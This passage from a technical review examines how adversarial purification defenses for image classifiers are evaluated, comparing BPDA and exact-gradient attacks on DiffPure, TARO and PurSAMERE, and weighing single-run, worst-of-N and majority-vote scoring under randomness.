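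Neither of the last two figures is a good estimate of worst-case accuracy, because AutoAttack works poorly against randomness, as Lee and Kim's tests on DiffPure showed. Score-Opt-O, an older purifier in the TARO comparison, scored higher under AutoAttack with complete gradients (74.22%) than under PGD with the one-step approximation (64.96%). The comparison still needs a test of PGD through the complete optimization. Wesego and Rooshenas found that TARO stayed robust after they removed a gradient-blocking operation from the purifier, but that test also appears to have used the one-step approximation.

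Sometimes the exact derivative is useless. Du and colleagues studied a purifier that takes 1,500 noisy steps downhill on a learned energy function. The original network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the exact derivative of each step is the identity matrix $I$. The identity approximation is therefore exact here, but it misses jumps in the output, as the true slope of a rounding function does.

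The researchers therefore trained a similar energy function with smooth curves in place of the corners. BPDA left this version with 49.80% accuracy, close to the 53.5% they measured for the original, while the exact gradient left 6.08%. The 6.08% figure applies only to the smooth version, and extending it to the original would require running the same adversarial images through the original network. Hill had helped design the original purifier, so this is another case of a defender helping to break his own work.

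### What a deterministic purifier can claim

One response to arguments about luck is to remove the randomness. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) fixes the random seeds, so the same input always gives the same output, and lets the attacker know the seeds. Its purifier works through 232 noise levels, searching near the submitted image for one that a denoising model can reconstruct well even after noise is added.

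A misclassified image therefore stays misclassified on every run, so one run is enough to score it, and an attacker gains nothing by submitting it again.

Hoang and colleagues tested the purifier only against BPDA with the identity approximation and a gray-box attack that ignored the purifier. Its accuracy was 69.08% against 20 steps of BPDA at a limit of 8/255, and 67.9% against 200 steps on a smaller set of images. Accuracy under the best attack is therefore at most about 68%, and may be lower by an amount these tests don't measure.

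The figures also changed with the distance that the purifier may move an image:

| Purification distance ($\ell_2$) | No attack | BPDA, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 69.08% |

A longer search may remove more of the adversarial change, but it also takes the output farther from the input, which could make the identity approximation worse. An evaluation with BPDA can't separate these two effects.

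Hoang and colleagues justify BPDA by arguing that the purifier isn't readily differentiable because it clips values and runs an iterative optimization. But clipping has a derivative almost everywhere, and Du and colleagues differentiated an iterative purifier with 1,500 steps. Attacking PurSAMERE with exact gradients would require the second-order terms that CLIPure's evaluation left out, but checkpointing should make this possible.

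The comparison with other purifiers is doubtful too. Hoang and colleagues list DiffPure's accuracy as 42.2% "under BPDA" and credit the figure to *ADBM*. But *ADBM* describes its main attack as using the full gradient, and in Du and colleagues' test at the same limit, DiffPure kept more than 80% accuracy under BPDA. The 42.2% figure is very close to DiffPure's accuracy under exact gradients, so the table probably compares PurSAMERE under a weak attack with DiffPure under a strong one.

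Hoang and colleagues' other comparison is with *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which also gave the attacker the random values. It concludes that diffusion purifiers rely on randomness to evade effective attacks and do little to remove adversarial changes. They report that an ordinary diffusion purifier kept only 16.8% accuracy in that setting. This result helps explain where the protection comes from, but it isn't a fair measure of a defense that draws fresh random numbers for each input, since Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defender to keep those numbers secret.

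### Whether one misclassification is a success

With fresh noise on every run, an image has a probability of being misread instead of a fixed label. Suppose the classifier misreads an attacked image in 20% of runs. Someone who gets one try succeeds 20% of the time. Someone who gets ten independent tries succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.2)^{10}=1-0.8^{10}\approx0.89$$

If the system instead purifies the image 11 times and takes a majority vote, the result is wrong only if at least six runs are wrong. The probability of that is about 1.2% by the binomial formula. The table repeats the calculation for two other images.

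| Share of runs that misread the image | One run fails | At least one of 10 fails | Majority of 11 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 60% | over 99.9% | 75% |

An evaluator should choose the rule that matches how the system will run.

Single-run scoring suits a system that purifies each image once and gives the attacker one try. Kassis and colleagues call it statistically invalid because one run is weak evidence about a particular image. They are right about individual images, but the errors largely average out over several hundred. In a test by Du and colleagues, three attacks on the same 60 images gave accuracies of 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with one purification per image. Averaging over 50 purifications narrowed the range to 55.00–58.33%. With 500 images, the single-run spread would be about a third as large.

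The final run must use fresh noise, though. Suppose an attack does nothing and the classifier misreads an image in only 2% of runs. A program that runs the defense once at each of 100 attack steps and stops at the first error will still mark the image as broken 87% of the time. Du and colleagues warn that counting the first error seen during the search exaggerates an attack's success. When they reran *DiffAttack* and tested its finished images on fresh noise, DiffPure's accuracy was 55.49%, instead of the published 46.88%. A defender who promised protection against a single try can fairly object to counting the first error.

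Worst-of-$N$ scoring counts an image as robust only if all $N$ runs classify it correctly. This fits a system that allows $N$ retries and where one success is enough for the attacker. Wang, Fu and colleagues give the example of a login check, which might block a user after ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues point out that someone trying to get past a spam or phishing filter may be able to retry without limit. Given enough tries, any image with a nonzero chance of being misclassified will get through.

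An evaluator can't calculate this risk from single-run accuracy. Imagine one purifier that misreads every image in 20% of runs, and another that always misreads a fifth of the images and never the rest. Both have 80% single-run accuracy, but after ten tries the first has withstood the attack on 11% of images and the second on 80%. Wang, Fu and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of the risk from $M$ tries requires at least $M$ runs per image. For DiffPure at a limit of 8/255, single-run scoring gave 59.6% and ten-run scoring 41.7%. (The paper prints these labels the other way round, but surviving ten runs can't be more likely than surviving one.)

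Worst-of-$N$ scoring also counts the purifier's ordinary mistakes. In the same experiments, DiffPure classified 90.98% of unattacked images correctly on an average run, but only 76.56% correctly on all $N$ runs. Evaluators should report the second figure beside the result under attack, or readers will attribute these ordinary mistakes to the attack. Worst-of-$N$ scoring can also hide differences between attacks. At a limit of 4/255, average accuracy was 6 points higher under BPDA than under PGD, but worst-of-$N$ accuracy was almost equal, at 40.82% and 41.02%.

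Majority-vote scoring suits only a system that actually votes. Kassis and colleagues propose one and find a partial but meaningful gain in robustness. Du and colleagues average over 50 purifications, which works much like a vote. Averaging raised DiffPure's accuracy from 80.39% to 86.08% under BPDA, which left most images misclassified in fewer than half of runs. It lowered accuracy from 43.53% to 41.76% under the exact gradient, because more of the attacked images were misclassified in most runs, and for those a vote makes the error more consistent. The system also has to run dozens of purifications per image.

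Kassis and colleagues report another attack that reduces accuracy to nearly 0% even with voting. It makes smooth changes spread over many neighboring pixels, which the noise doesn't mask. Wesego and Rooshenas note that it limits the change by a measure of visual similarity instead of a maximum change per pixel. The result matters to an operator who worries about any inconspicuous change, but a designer who claimed robustness only to changes of at most 8/255 per pixel can fairly say that the attack didn't test that claim.
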